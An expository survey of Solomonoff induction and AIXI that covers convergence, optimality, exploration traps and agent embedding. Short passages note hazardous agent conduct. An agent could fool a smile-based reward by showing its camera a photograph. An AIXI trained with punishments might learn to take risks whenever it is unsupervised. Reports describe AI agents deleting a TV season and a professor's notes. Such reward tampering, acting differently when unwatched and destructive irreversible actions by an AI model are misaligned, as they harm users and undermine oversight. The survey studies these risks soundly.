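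Step 1 of the proof also shows that convergence does not depend on a preference for short programs, since any positive weight is enough. If a 100-bit law had a weight of 2^(−1000) instead of 2^(−100), the bound on the total error would rise from 69 to 693, but the predictions would still converge. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, therefore doubts that the theorem does much to justify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses.

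### A box that answers halting questions

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines aliens who offer to sell humanity black boxes that can do this, answering one question an hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no mistakes. But an AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It uses a prior like Solomonoff's, which gives zero probability to the existence of such a box, so it concludes that the sample has been right by chance.

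Dai thinks people would sensibly come to believe the aliens, so the prior does not fully capture what we mean by learning from experience. Adding hypotheses that can use a halting box does not solve the problem, because programs that use such a box have a harder halting problem of their own, and the new prior gives zero probability to a device that solves it. Dai also considers weighting hypotheses by the length of their shortest description in the language of set theory, but that prior would still rule out a device that could determine whether any statement of set theory is true. The post does not decide whether the formalism or the intuition is wrong.

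However, the AI in the story is wrong to attribute the results to chance. It could suppose that the box runs each program for a very large number of steps and reports whether the program has stopped. This hypothesis is computable and fits all the tests if the number of steps is large enough.

M would predict the box's answers extremely well. Suppose the scientists ask whether each of the first 2^20 (about a million) programs on some standard list halts. A program can work out all the answers if it is given the number of "yes" answers. It runs all the listed programs side by side until that many have halted, and the others never will. The number takes about 20 bits to write down. M's total log loss on the million answers is therefore at most about 20 bits, plus the length of some fixed instructions and a few bits to specify the number of questions. Assigning probability 1/2 to each answer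 would give a loss of about a million bits.

M can do this only because it is itself uncomputable. If a program assumes that too many of the answers are "yes", it will wait forever for more programs to halt, and there is no general way to tell in advance which numbers are too high.

M would fail completely to predict the output of some other uncomputable boxes. One such box could compute M's next forecast and then print whichever of two symbols M gives the lower probability. M would lose about one bit on every symbol and never improve. A halting box would be enough to build this box, or at least a close approximation, because it could be used to calculate M to any accuracy.

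### Matching the best computable predictor

No computable predictor would do much better than M against this box. M is a Bayesian mixture, so its total log loss is at most log(1/w) more than that of any predictor it gives weight w. If M loses a million bits on the first million symbols, a computable predictor with a weight of 2^(−100) loses at least 999,900 bits.

This guarantee uses the same inequality as step 1 of the convergence proof, with a competing predictor in place of the true distribution, but does not require averaging over data from μ.

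| | Convergence theorem | Log-loss guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| What must be computable | The true distribution | The competing predictor |
| Which data it covers | An average over data from the true distribution | Every possible string |
| What M achieves | Forecasts that approach the true probabilities | A total loss at most a constant above the competitor's |

Sterkenburg calls the first kind of result reliability and the second optimality. Optimality is easier to defend as universal because the prediction methods people can write down and use are presumably computable, while we do not know whether nature is. Sterkenburg compares the argument to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which tried to show that induction works if any method does, without claiming that it always works.

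M can match the best computable predictor without finding the truth. In the case of the halting box, the program that answers the first million questions doesn't help with the second million, so M has to rely on a new program with a larger number in it. Its forecasts remain good, but it keeps replacing its explanation of the box and never arrives at the right one. This isn't a problem for an agent that only wants to predict the answers, but an agent that wants to know what kind of thing the box is would be permanently mistaken.

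The guarantee also applies to total loss, so M's forecasts need not get closer to those of the best predictor. M can do better than that predictor on some symbols and worse on others indefinitely. Sterkenburg notes that for any two Solomonoff priors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never come to agree.

### The cost of a computable approximation

A usable predictor has to be computable, but no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument for this in 1963, as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. For any computable predictor, a program can calculate the predictor's forecasts and build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor never learns it.

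For Laplace's rule, the pattern is simple. The rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 before the first toss, so we choose tails. It then gives heads a probability of 1/3, so we choose heads, which brings the forecast back to 1/2. If we keep choosing the less likely outcome, and choose tails whenever the forecast is exactly 1/2, we get tails, heads, tails, heads forever. The pattern is easy to see, but Laplace's rule uses only the counts of heads and tails, not their order, so its forecasts stay close to 1/2.

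Programs can approximate M(x) from below, but nobody can tell when the resulting forecast is close to its final value. A forecast is the ratio M(x followed by a)/M(x), and the approximations to both numbers increase as the calculation continues. If they are 0.02 and 0.04, the forecast is 50 per cent. If the second then rises to 0.08, the forecast falls to 25 per cent, and if the first later rises to 0.06, the forecast goes up to 75 per cent. The forecast eventually converges, but anyone who needs to use it has to stop the calculation at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

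This leads to a dilemma, which Sterkenburg attributes to Neth (2023). Critics of Solomonoff induction often object that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, which determines which programs are short. The usual reply is that the choice doesn't matter in the long run, because the predictions of different Solomonoff priors converge when the data come from a computable distribution. Another common objection is that nobody can compute the prior, and the usual reply is to use a computable approximation. Neth argues that one cannot give both replies, because computable approximations need not converge.

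By Putnam's argument, for any computable approximation A there is a sequence in which A never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half. Suppose the data follow this sequence, and another computable approximation, B, gives the whole sequence a positive probability. B's probability for the correct next symbol will approach one, so more data will never bring the two forecasts together.

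A defender could rule out such cases by allowing only approximations that agree on which sequences have zero probability. But every computable approximation gives zero probability to some computable sequence, so the allowed approximations would all exclude some of the same computable sequences. That would be a substantive assumption about the world, of the kind the Solomonoff prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

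Sterkenburg adds that the advice to "approximate the Solomonoff prior" gives almost no guidance on which predictor to prefer. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine and limit on computing time.

*An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* (Wyeth, 2026) removes a different problem. M includes programs that may stop printing, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one. A mixture of only proper computable distributions would avoid this, but no program can list exactly those distributions, because none can reliably determine which programs define one. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik had conjectured that such a mixture could not be approximated even in the weak sense that applies to M's forecasts.

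Wyeth proved that it can. The method checks each program's probabilities in stages. If the probabilities are inconsistent or the program stops producing them, the method keeps the finite set produced so far and completes it in a standard way. A program that already defines a proper distribution is unaffected. The resulting mixture also matches every computable predictor up to a constant, so M is less special than it seemed. However, the mixture's forecasts are still computable only in the limit, so Neth's dilemma remains.

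### Is physics computable?

Whether the convergence theorem applies to our world depends on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which in one version says that a computer could simulate any physical process to any required accuracy. The original Church–Turing thesis says that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules.

Hutter argues that the computable distributions include all of today's valid physical theories, and that an uncomputable physical system would overturn the generally accepted Church–Turing thesis. But such a system would contradict only the physical version of the thesis, which has less support than the original. Sterkenburg says the claim that nature is computable is hard to evaluate. One reason is that every finite set of data is computable, since a program can contain a copy of it. No experiment could therefore prove that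 a process is uncomputable or that all processes are computable.

Longley (2006), in *On the calculating power of Laplace's demon (Part I)*, separates two questions: whether a physical device could calculate something that no Turing machine can, and whether a computer could simulate what a physical theory describes. Solomonoff's theorem depends on the second question. A computer may be unable to simulate what a theory describes even if nobody could build a device that calculates more than a Turing machine can.

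#### The wave equation

In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that the wave equation in three dimensions allows a wave whose initial shape is computable but whose later shape is not.

A spherical wave shows how this can happen. Suppose the wave starts at rest and its initial height is g(r), which depends only on the distance r from a central point. If the wave travels at speed 1, its height at the centre at time t is g(t) + t × g′(t), where g′ is the slope of g. The later height depends on the slope of the initial wave as well as its height, and a computable function can have an uncomputable slope.

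To construct such a function, number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let α be the number between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it does not. No program can calculate α to arbitrary precision, because such a program would solve the halting problem. Let αₙ be the estimate of α obtained by running the first n programs for n steps each. These estimates are easy to calculate, and they approach α as n grows.

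The initial wave has height 0 at r = 1 and height 2^(−n) × αₙ at r = 1 + 2^(−n), with a smooth curve in between. The other side of r = 1 has the same shape with the sign reversed. The height is computable because it is so close to zero near r = 1 that the later estimates hardly affect it. But the slope at r = 1 is the limit of the estimates, α. At time 1, the height at the centre is g(1) + g′(1) = 0 + α.

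Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong later showed that a computer can calculate how the wave develops if it receives the initial slope as well as the initial height. The example also needs infinitely fine detail. If r = 1 corresponds to one metre, the detail for n = 116 is about 10^(−35) metres across. This is the Planck scale, and Longley points out that we do not know whether space is continuous below it. So although the wave equation is uncomputable in a certain mathematical sense, this is weak evidence that anything in nature is uncomputable.

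#### Endless computation in a finite time

In some solutions of Einstein's equations of general relativity, an observer could also find out whether a program halts. These solutions, called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, contain a path along which time goes on forever, and a single event elsewhere that can receive signals from every point on that path. A computer could travel along the path, running the program and sending a signal if the program halted. The observer could reach the event after a finite time by their own clock. If no signal had arrived by then, the observer would know that the program never halts.

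The idealized solution for a rotating black hole has this property. The computer stays outside while the observer falls in and reaches an inner boundary. The observer would receive light from the whole future of the outside universe in a finite time, but that light would arrive with ever greater energy, which physicists expect to destroy the inner boundary or make it unstable. The computer would also need unlimited memory and energy, and it could never break down. A real black hole should evaporate eventually, which would cut the endless path short. General relativity does not by itself rule out a halting box, but nobody has a plausible way to build one.

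#### Uncomputable constants

A constant of nature could also be uncomputable, as almost all real numbers are. This would make very little difference to prediction. Hutter shows that if the true distribution μ is not among the hypotheses but a good approximation to it is, the upper bound on the total error rises only by the total relative entropy between μ and the approximation.

A coin's chance of heads could be an uncomputable number near one half. A program that gives this number to 20 binary digits is wrong by at most about one millionth. The 20 digits add about 14 to the limit on the total error, and the inaccuracy adds about 2 × 10^(−12) per toss, or 2 over a trillion tosses. Each further digit reduces this second amount by a factor of four.

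### Quantum computers and Quantum AIXI

In quantum theory, measurement results are random, and a random sequence is almost certain to be uncomputable. The theorem can still apply, because it requires only that the probabilities be computable.

Quantum computers do not extend the range of what is computable either, because an ordinary computer can simulate them. The state of n quantum bits consists of 2^n numbers, which an ordinary computer can store and update step by step. For 20 quantum bits that is about a million numbers. For 300 it is about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Such a simulation would be impractically slow, but it would finish given enough memory and time. The Solomonoff prior depends on the length of a program and not on how long it takes to run, so slow simulation does not reduce the weight it gives to quantum worlds. An approximation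 with a limit on computing time may leave them out.

*Quantum AIXI* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a version of AIXI that uses quantum theory throughout. The environments are operations on quantum states, and the agent's memory can be a quantum state. The agent can act by measuring its environment, which usually disturbs it, or by changing the environment's state without measuring it. An environment's weight depends on the length of the shortest program with which a universal quantum computer can approximate it. When all the quantities behave classically, the theory reduces to ordinary AIXI.

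One of Perrier's reasons for the change is that entangled particles can violate Bell's inequality, a result that no classical theory with local hidden variables can reproduce. But AIXI's environment programs do not have to be local. A program that receives the settings of both filters in the CHSH game can calculate the angle between them and produce winning answers 85.4 per cent of the time. Perrier also relies on the Kochen–Specker theorem, which rules out certain theories in which every measurement's result is fixed in advance, regardless of which other measurements accompany it. An ordinary environment program can let the result depend on all the agent's actions, so the theorem does not exclude it either.

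Perrier's definition uses programs made of ordinary bits. A classical machine could run the same programs if it were first given a fixed set of instructions for simulating a quantum computer, so the new weights should not differ much from the old ones. The larger change is to the agent, which can have quantum memory and become entangled with its environment.

Perrier also sketches a convergence result. After t steps, the expected relative entropy between the true state and the agent's estimate would be at most

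[K(Q) ln 2 + ln(1 + g)] / t

where K(Q) is now the length of the shortest quantum-computer program for the true environment Q, and g measures the combined weight of all the other environments relative to it. The sketch assumes that K(Q) and g are finite, that the agent's measurements reveal almost everything about the state, and that the state changes little on average from one step to the next, whatever the agent does. Perrier describes convergence as an open question, because a full proof would have to deal with the effect of each measurement on later ones. Solomonoff's theorem for ordinary data needs neither complete measurements nor a stable environment.

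## Acting in a world where mistakes can be undone

Solomonoff's theorem suits an agent that only watches, such as a weather forecaster. AIXI also acts, and its actions affect which data it receives. Part of the theorem carries over, in that AIXI's estimate of the reward from its own policy approaches the true value in any computable environment. But AIXI might not learn what other policies would have earned. Someone who always eats at the same restaurant can learn to predict every meal there and never find out that the one next door is better.

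### Two doors

Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. The left door always gives a reward of 0.5 and brings the agent back to the same choice. The right door leads to a room the agent can never leave, where the reward at every step is 1 in the good world and 0 in the bad world. The two worlds look the same until the agent opens the right door.

An agent that always takes the left door predicts its rewards perfectly in both worlds, but gets only half the possible reward in the good one. An agent that opens the right door at once gets the most reward possible in the good world and none in the bad one.

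Waiting does not help. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps and opens the right door at step k. It loses 0.5 for each of the k − 1 steps it waited if the world is good, and 0.5 for each of the 1,001 − k steps that remain if the world is bad. These two losses add up to 500 for every k, and also if the agent never opens the door. If the agent chooses k at random, the expected losses still add up to 500. Every policy therefore has an expected loss of at least 250 in one of the two worlds. This is at least 0.25 per step, and a longer run does not lower that bound.

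Learning theorists use "regret" to mean the total loss compared with the best policy for that world. They usually count a problem as learnable if some algorithm's regret per step shrinks to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The room with reward 0 is a trap because entering it permanently rules out better outcomes.

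AIXI would open the right door if it gave the good world a probability above one half. That probability comes entirely from its prior, since nothing it sees behind the left door is evidence about which world it is in.

### Doing as well as possible from here

In 2011 Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined a standard that ignores past mistakes. Let V^π(h) be the expected reward of policy π after history h, averaged over the future with less weight on later steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let V*(h) be the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in every one of them, the following holds with probability 1:

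V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this gap over time goes to zero.

Once an agent is in the room where the reward is 0, the best possible value is 0, and the agent achieves it. An agent that opens the right door is therefore asymptotically optimal in both worlds, while one that stays with the left door falls short in the good world. So asymptotic optimality requires the agent to risk opening the right door, however unlikely the good world is.

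### Why Pareto optimality means so little

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, even a policy that repeats one action forever.

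If a rival policy does better than policy π in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history h. Leike and Hutter construct another environment that reproduces h, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π there, so it does not match or beat π in every environment. The new environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to store only a finite history and one action.

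The permanent reward and punishment make the difference as large as possible, but a single reward for copying π at that moment would be enough. Excluding traps would therefore not make Pareto optimality a useful standard for such a wide range of environments.

### A prior that freezes AIXI

An agent has to balance exploring, which may reveal something better, against exploiting what it already knows. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI solves this problem "automatically, or rather, implicitly". The solution depends on the prior, and Leike and Hutter showed that some priors make it very bad.

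The construction starts with any computable policy π and an ordinary universal mixture ξ, a weighted average of all computable environments. It then defines an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, the reward is 0 forever. The new prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. This prior still gives every computable environment some weight, so it meets the formal requirements for a universal prior.

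As long as AIXI follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights. If ε is 0.01, AIXI remains 99 per cent sure that any deviation would lead to a trap. The value of deviating is at most 0.01/1.01, slightly less than 0.01, so AIXI keeps following π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior could keep AIXI following a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, although random guessing would get half.

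Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In pure prediction, data keep arriving and eventually correct a bad prior. AIXI can get the evidence that could correct this prior only through an action it will not take.

Requiring that a prior's universal machine and a standard one can simulate each other with short programs would not reliably exclude dogmatic priors. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to simulate the standard one, and the reverse program is also fairly short if π is simple. Someone would also still have to choose the standard machine.

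The same problem affects a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which scores a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if it uses the same prior as the measure. But for any version of AIXI, some universal prior gives it a score close to 0 and the best policy a score close to 1.

### When AIXI stops exploring

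Meulemans and colleagues recount that researchers had conjectured that AIXI was strongly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau proved that it is not, even without a dogmatic prior. For any prior that includes all computable environments, AIXI eventually settles for less reward than it could get in some of them.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with a simpler prior. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action either gives 0 forever, with probability 1/2, or gives 0 until some step i and 1 from then on. Each possible i, starting from 0, has probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)). A reward at each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the same reward one step earlier.

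At step 0, the probability that the risky action already gives a reward of 1 is 0.25. Trying it once, and returning to the safe action if it fails, is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. This is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore early on. But suppose it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that this action will never give a reward is now 102/103, so a further try is worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455. This is less than 0.5, so the agent takes the safe action from then on and never learns whether the risky action starts to give a reward later, for example at step 1,000.

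This world contains no trap, and a failed try loses the agent only half a point. The agent calculates correctly from its prior but still loses half of the available reward forever.

### Inq

To be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, an agent can never permanently stop exploring, because the environment might change after the agent's last test. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in this class. A random policy can instead explore with a probability that shrinks towards zero and still explore infinitely often. If the probability at step t is 1/t, for example, the expected number of explorations is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without bound. But this schedule can miss opportunities that become rarer over time, such as one that appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

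*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) solved this with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. For each length m, Inq finds the m-step expedition that would teach it the most, measured by how much it expects its probabilities over environments to change. It takes the next step of that expedition with a probability proportional to the expected information, up to a maximum of 1/(m²(m + 1)). Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Inq decides again at every step, so it completes a long expedition only if it happens to continue each time. If it committed in advance, long expeditions would keep lowering its value.

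Inq's prior contains finite uncertainty, so Inq has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring falls to zero. By then it can predict the results of any course of action over any fixed number of steps, including actions it rarely takes.

Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if it has a bounded horizon, meaning that the number of future steps that carry almost all the weight in its plans does not grow without limit. For instance, if each step counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before, the next 459 steps always carry 99 per cent of the weight.

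*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, an agent that predicts its future reward directly instead of modelling the environment. AIQI explores at random at a small constant rate forever. It can come within any chosen distance of the optimal value if its set of predictors includes the true one. This condition is another form of realizability.

### Why trying everything is fatal

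Cohen and colleagues' 2020 theorem shows the downside of these guarantees. It applies to an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, provided the true environment does not offer a value that approaches 1, the maximum. With probability 1, any given event then either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with ordinary powers in the real world would have ways to destroy itself.

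The proof first shows that the agent tries everything. Suppose it keeps having the opportunity to perform some sequence of actions but does so only five times. A second environment could match the real one until the sixth performance and then give a reward of 1 forever. The agent never performs the sequence a sixth time, so its history is the same in both environments. But in the second, it keeps choosing actions with a value clearly below 1 when it could get 1, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. This contradicts the first premise.

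The agent must therefore repeat every such sequence infinitely often, including dangerous ones. If a sequence has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

AIQI has the same problem for a simpler reason. If it explores once in 1,000 steps and has ten possible actions, each action has at least a one in 10,000 chance at every step. A fatal sequence of three actions then has at least a one in a trillion chance each time it is available, so AIQI will eventually perform it if it keeps becoming available.

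The theorem does not establish when the disaster will happen, and it applies only to agents that treat every computable environment as possible. As a child, one of its authors wondered whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, and he was sensible not to try. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe AIXI's decision to stop exploring as reasonable.

Some proposed agents avoid traps by deferring to a human mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) instead lets the agent abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar. Abstaining helps only where doing nothing is safe, which it isn't for an agent driving a car on a motorway.

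### Worlds without traps

Suppose the room that gives a reward of 0 has an exit, and leaving takes 100 steps, during which the agent gets no reward. The agent can open the right door, come back if necessary and take the left door from then on. With this strategy it loses nothing in the good world and 50 points in the bad world, or 0.00005 per step over a million steps.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a general version of this result. He compares an agent that always follows the best policy with one that follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the best. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from step t onward approaches zero as t grows. In a recoverable environment, if an agent's expected gap from the optimal value shrinks to zero, so does its regret per step. The theorem requires that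 later steps never count for more than earlier ones, that every step counts for something, and that the agent's horizon grows more slowly than time.

One agent that qualifies uses Thompson sampling. It picks an environment at random, according to the probability it currently assigns to each, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again.

A world is not always recoverable in this sense just because the agent can escape its mistakes. If each step counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before, a 100-step delay reduces the agent's value by about 63 per cent, whether it happens at the start or after a million steps. The delay becomes negligible only if the agent's horizon keeps growing. But Inq's theorem requires a bounded horizon, so combining it with Leike's would require a world in which recovery keeps getting faster.

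Even in a world without traps, a dogmatic prior can stop AIXI from exploring, because the prior still includes environments with traps. Optimality can be guaranteed if the prior excludes traps too. A Bayesian agent whose horizon grows without limit is strongly asymptotically optimal if it considers only environments in which the next state depends just on the current state and action, and in which every state keeps recurring whatever the agent does.

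For worlds like this with finitely many states, Leike cites a regret bound roughly proportional to d × S × √(A × T), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, T the number of steps, and d the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another. Quadrupling T only doubles the bound. If the world had a trap, d would be infinite and the bound would not limit regret.

### Physics and accidents

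Leike notes that a physical system with finite volume and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. This is a reason to think the environment is computable, but it does not show that an agent can get from any state to any other.

The laws of mechanics work equally well forwards and backwards in time. Henri Poincaré proved that an isolated mechanical system in a closed container almost always returns close to its starting state eventually, but this can take an extremely long time. If a gas of just 100 molecules spreads from one half of a box into the other, the chance of finding all of them back in the first half at a given moment is 2^(−100), or about one in 10^30. A pump could put them back sooner, but it would use up energy. Because the supply of usable energy is limited, an agent can undo many mistakes, but not an unlimited number.

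Some mistakes cannot be repaired in practice. Plaut and colleagues point out that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an AI agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, destroying months of work.

People can make some mistakes reversible by preparing for them. On 4 November 2026, Anthropic's AI system Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to the law professor William Baude, who had asked it to renumber some pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude recovered the files only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them. An agent that tried every action would eventually delete any backup it could reach.

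## The boundary between agent and environment

In the example of the two doors, an agent that makes a mistake loses its future rewards but is unharmed. Whatever happens, AIXI continues to receive observations and choose the action with the highest expected reward. Its hypotheses cannot describe a world that interferes with this process. Critics call the underlying assumption Cartesian separation, after Descartes's view that mind and body are distinct substances.

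### Where the separation enters

Each hypothesis ν in AIXI's mixture gives probabilities for the agent's percepts, given its actions. A percept e is an observation together with a reward:

ν(e₁, …, eₜ ‖ a₁, …, aₜ)

The double bar marks the actions as inputs. A hypothesis must make a prediction for every possible sequence of actions, but it gives no probabilities for the actions themselves. The actions come from the agent's policy, which AIXI's definition fixes in advance. When AIXI plans, it assumes it will keep maximizing expected reward at every later step.

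A program can therefore represent a world in which lightning destroys a robot's arm, so that later commands to the arm have no effect, but no program in the mixture can represent a world in which lightning changes the commands the agent chooses to give. Because the formalism excludes this possibility, no amount of evidence could lead the agent to consider it.

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) compares the setup to a wall with two slits, one for sensory information and one for motor signals. The setup also assumes that the agent and environment take turns, and that the environment does not change while the agent computes. AIXI would need infinite time to choose its first action. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) contrasts this setup with Stuart Russell's 1995 theory, which gives a program a fixed time for each step, such as a hundredth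 of a second, and substitutes a default action if the program has not finished.

In AIXI, rewards arrive through an input channel, whereas in a real machine they depend on sensors and wires that the agent may be able to reach. Soares imagines an agent that gets a reward whenever its camera shows smiling faces. The agent could put a photograph in front of the lens. AIXI can represent this plan and would count it as a success. A designer who wants real people to smile has to assume that the agent cannot manipulate the channel, because the theory does not prevent it.

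### An anvil on the computer

No computer can run AIXI itself, so arguments about its hardware concern machines that approximate it. A well-known objection is that such a machine might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen. The objection draws on arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* develops it as a dialogue with an imaginary defender of AIXI.

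One defense of AIXI is that it could learn a great deal about its own body. Engineers could attach a scanner that reports the state of each transistor, or hold a magnet near a component and let the agent see its arm slow down. They could also gradually lower its reward as it lifts an anvil, so that it would avoid the anvil without needing to understand why.

Bensinger replies that training AIXI with punishments would teach it which dangers its programmers notice and punish. The agent might learn that punishments stop when nobody is near the button that delivers them, and then go to the edge of a cliff when unsupervised. It might also accept a small punishment to find out whether there is a large reward at the bottom. A robot that has to rescue climbers could not be kept away from cliffs altogether.

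Hutter has long argued that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its own head, since people who believed in an immaterial soul still looked after their bodies. Critics answer that pain protects people, and that those who cannot feel it often injure themselves badly. But engineers could give a robot something similar by lowering its reward when sensors detect damage. The robot could learn to avoid low rewards long before it knew what caused them.

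The defence is fairly strong when the damage would only cut the agent off from the world. If covering the camera has always made the picture go dark, and disconnecting a motor has always made commands useless, a short program can predict that crushing the machine would do both. Bensinger suggests that AIXI might instead expect to move objects by telepathy once its body no longer got in the way. A program predicting this would normally need extra instructions, so it would start with a lower weight. But nobody has proved what AIXI would expect, and the answer may depend on how a program picks out the agent's percepts from its physical description of the world.

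Damage to the agent's reasoning is harder to deal with. In the discussion of his post *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, Soares argues that a bounded version of AIXI might notice that the contents of its memory chips match its calculations. But it would give up nothing to stop a cosmic ray from changing them, because it plans as if its calculations will be correct whatever happens to the chips.

### The Heating Up game

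Soares gives an example in which thinking has a physical effect. A box holds ten prizes. An agent can take one prize, or break the box open and take all ten. Working out how to break it open requires an enormous calculation. The box contains a thermometer, and it destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat.

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent stays cool and performs P | 1 |
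| The agent stays cool and performs X | 10 |
| The agent overheats | 0, whatever it does |

No environment program for AIXI can express this game, because the program receives only the agent's actions. Two agents that perform P after the same history must get the same reward, even if one chose P at once and the other spent a week trying to work out X.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers this a poor example. If an approximation of AIXI controls which calculations its hardware runs, it will learn their effects. If it has no such control, the game is unfair. Even then, it could learn from similar situations that it will heat up, and might decide to avoid such boxes.

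This reply shows that a practical machine could cope, but only if choosing a calculation counts as an action. AIXI, as defined, always completes the whole calculation before it acts, so it cannot choose to think less. Soares is also still right on the narrower point that Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence cannot test how well an agent plays this game, because it scores agents only in environments that receive nothing but their actions.

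### Radiation and hardened AIXI

In Wyeth's better version of the example, overheating makes the machine take actions it did not intend. Wyeth credits Samuel Alexander with a simpler case, in which a robot cleans up after a nuclear accident and radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its computer.

Suppose that closing a valve in one of these rooms earns a reward of 1 and opening it earns 0, while work elsewhere earns 0.6. The robot always tries to close the valve, but half the time the radiation makes it open the valve instead. Its memory records what it actually did:

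| What the robot intended | What it did | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Close | 1 |
| Close | Open | 0 |

If AIXI controls the robot, its hypotheses receive only the second column as input. They fit the data perfectly by predicting a reward of 1 for closing and 0 for opening. AIXI therefore expects to earn 1 by entering the room and closing the valve. It keeps going back and earns an average of 0.5, when it could have earned 0.6. It treats its past errors as if someone else had made them, so it doesn't use them to predict what it will do next time.

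Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant called hardened AIXI, which ignores the record of its actions. At every step, it recomputes what it would have chosen at each earlier step, given the percepts it had received by then. Its hypotheses take these intended actions, listed in the first column of the table, as inputs. It finds that trying to close the valve earns 1 only half the time, so it stays out of the room.

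This moves the faults from the agent's side of the boundary to the environment's. Let f be a rule that changes intended actions into actual ones, perhaps at random, and let μ be the environment. Let μ_f be an environment that receives the intended action, applies f to it and then behaves like μ. One can prove that

V(hardened AIXI with faults f, in μ) = V(AIXI without faults, in μ_f)

where V is the expected total reward. If μ and f are computable, so is μ_f, and AIXI's mixture already includes it. Hardened AIXI therefore deals with the faults as well as AIXI deals with any other feature of an unknown environment.

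The same method offers an answer to the anvil problem. Engineers could first interfere with the agent's computer in harmless ways. The agent could learn from the results how physical disturbances make its actions differ from its intentions. It could then infer that an anvil dropped on the computer would make them differ permanently, without having to regard itself as a physical object.

But the method needs an exact record of what the agent intended. A real machine only approximates AIXI's choices, and its approximation may improve with more time or a faster processor. When it recomputes an old decision, it may get a different answer simply because it can now calculate further, and it might then treat its earlier choice as a fault. Nobody has worked out in general how such a machine would behave.

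### Death as missing probability

Because some programs stop printing, AIXI's probabilities, like those of the Solomonoff prior, can add up to less than one. If AIXI gives a probability of 0.5 to one percept, 0.3 to another and nothing to the rest, 0.2 is missing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing amount as the agent's probability of dying:

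P(death at step t) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e ∣ history, aₜ)

An agent that receives no further percept cannot act again, because its policy chooses an action only after a percept. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI behaves exactly as if death were a state with zero reward that it could never leave. This is because a future missing from the sum adds nothing to the expected reward, just like a future in which every reward is 0.

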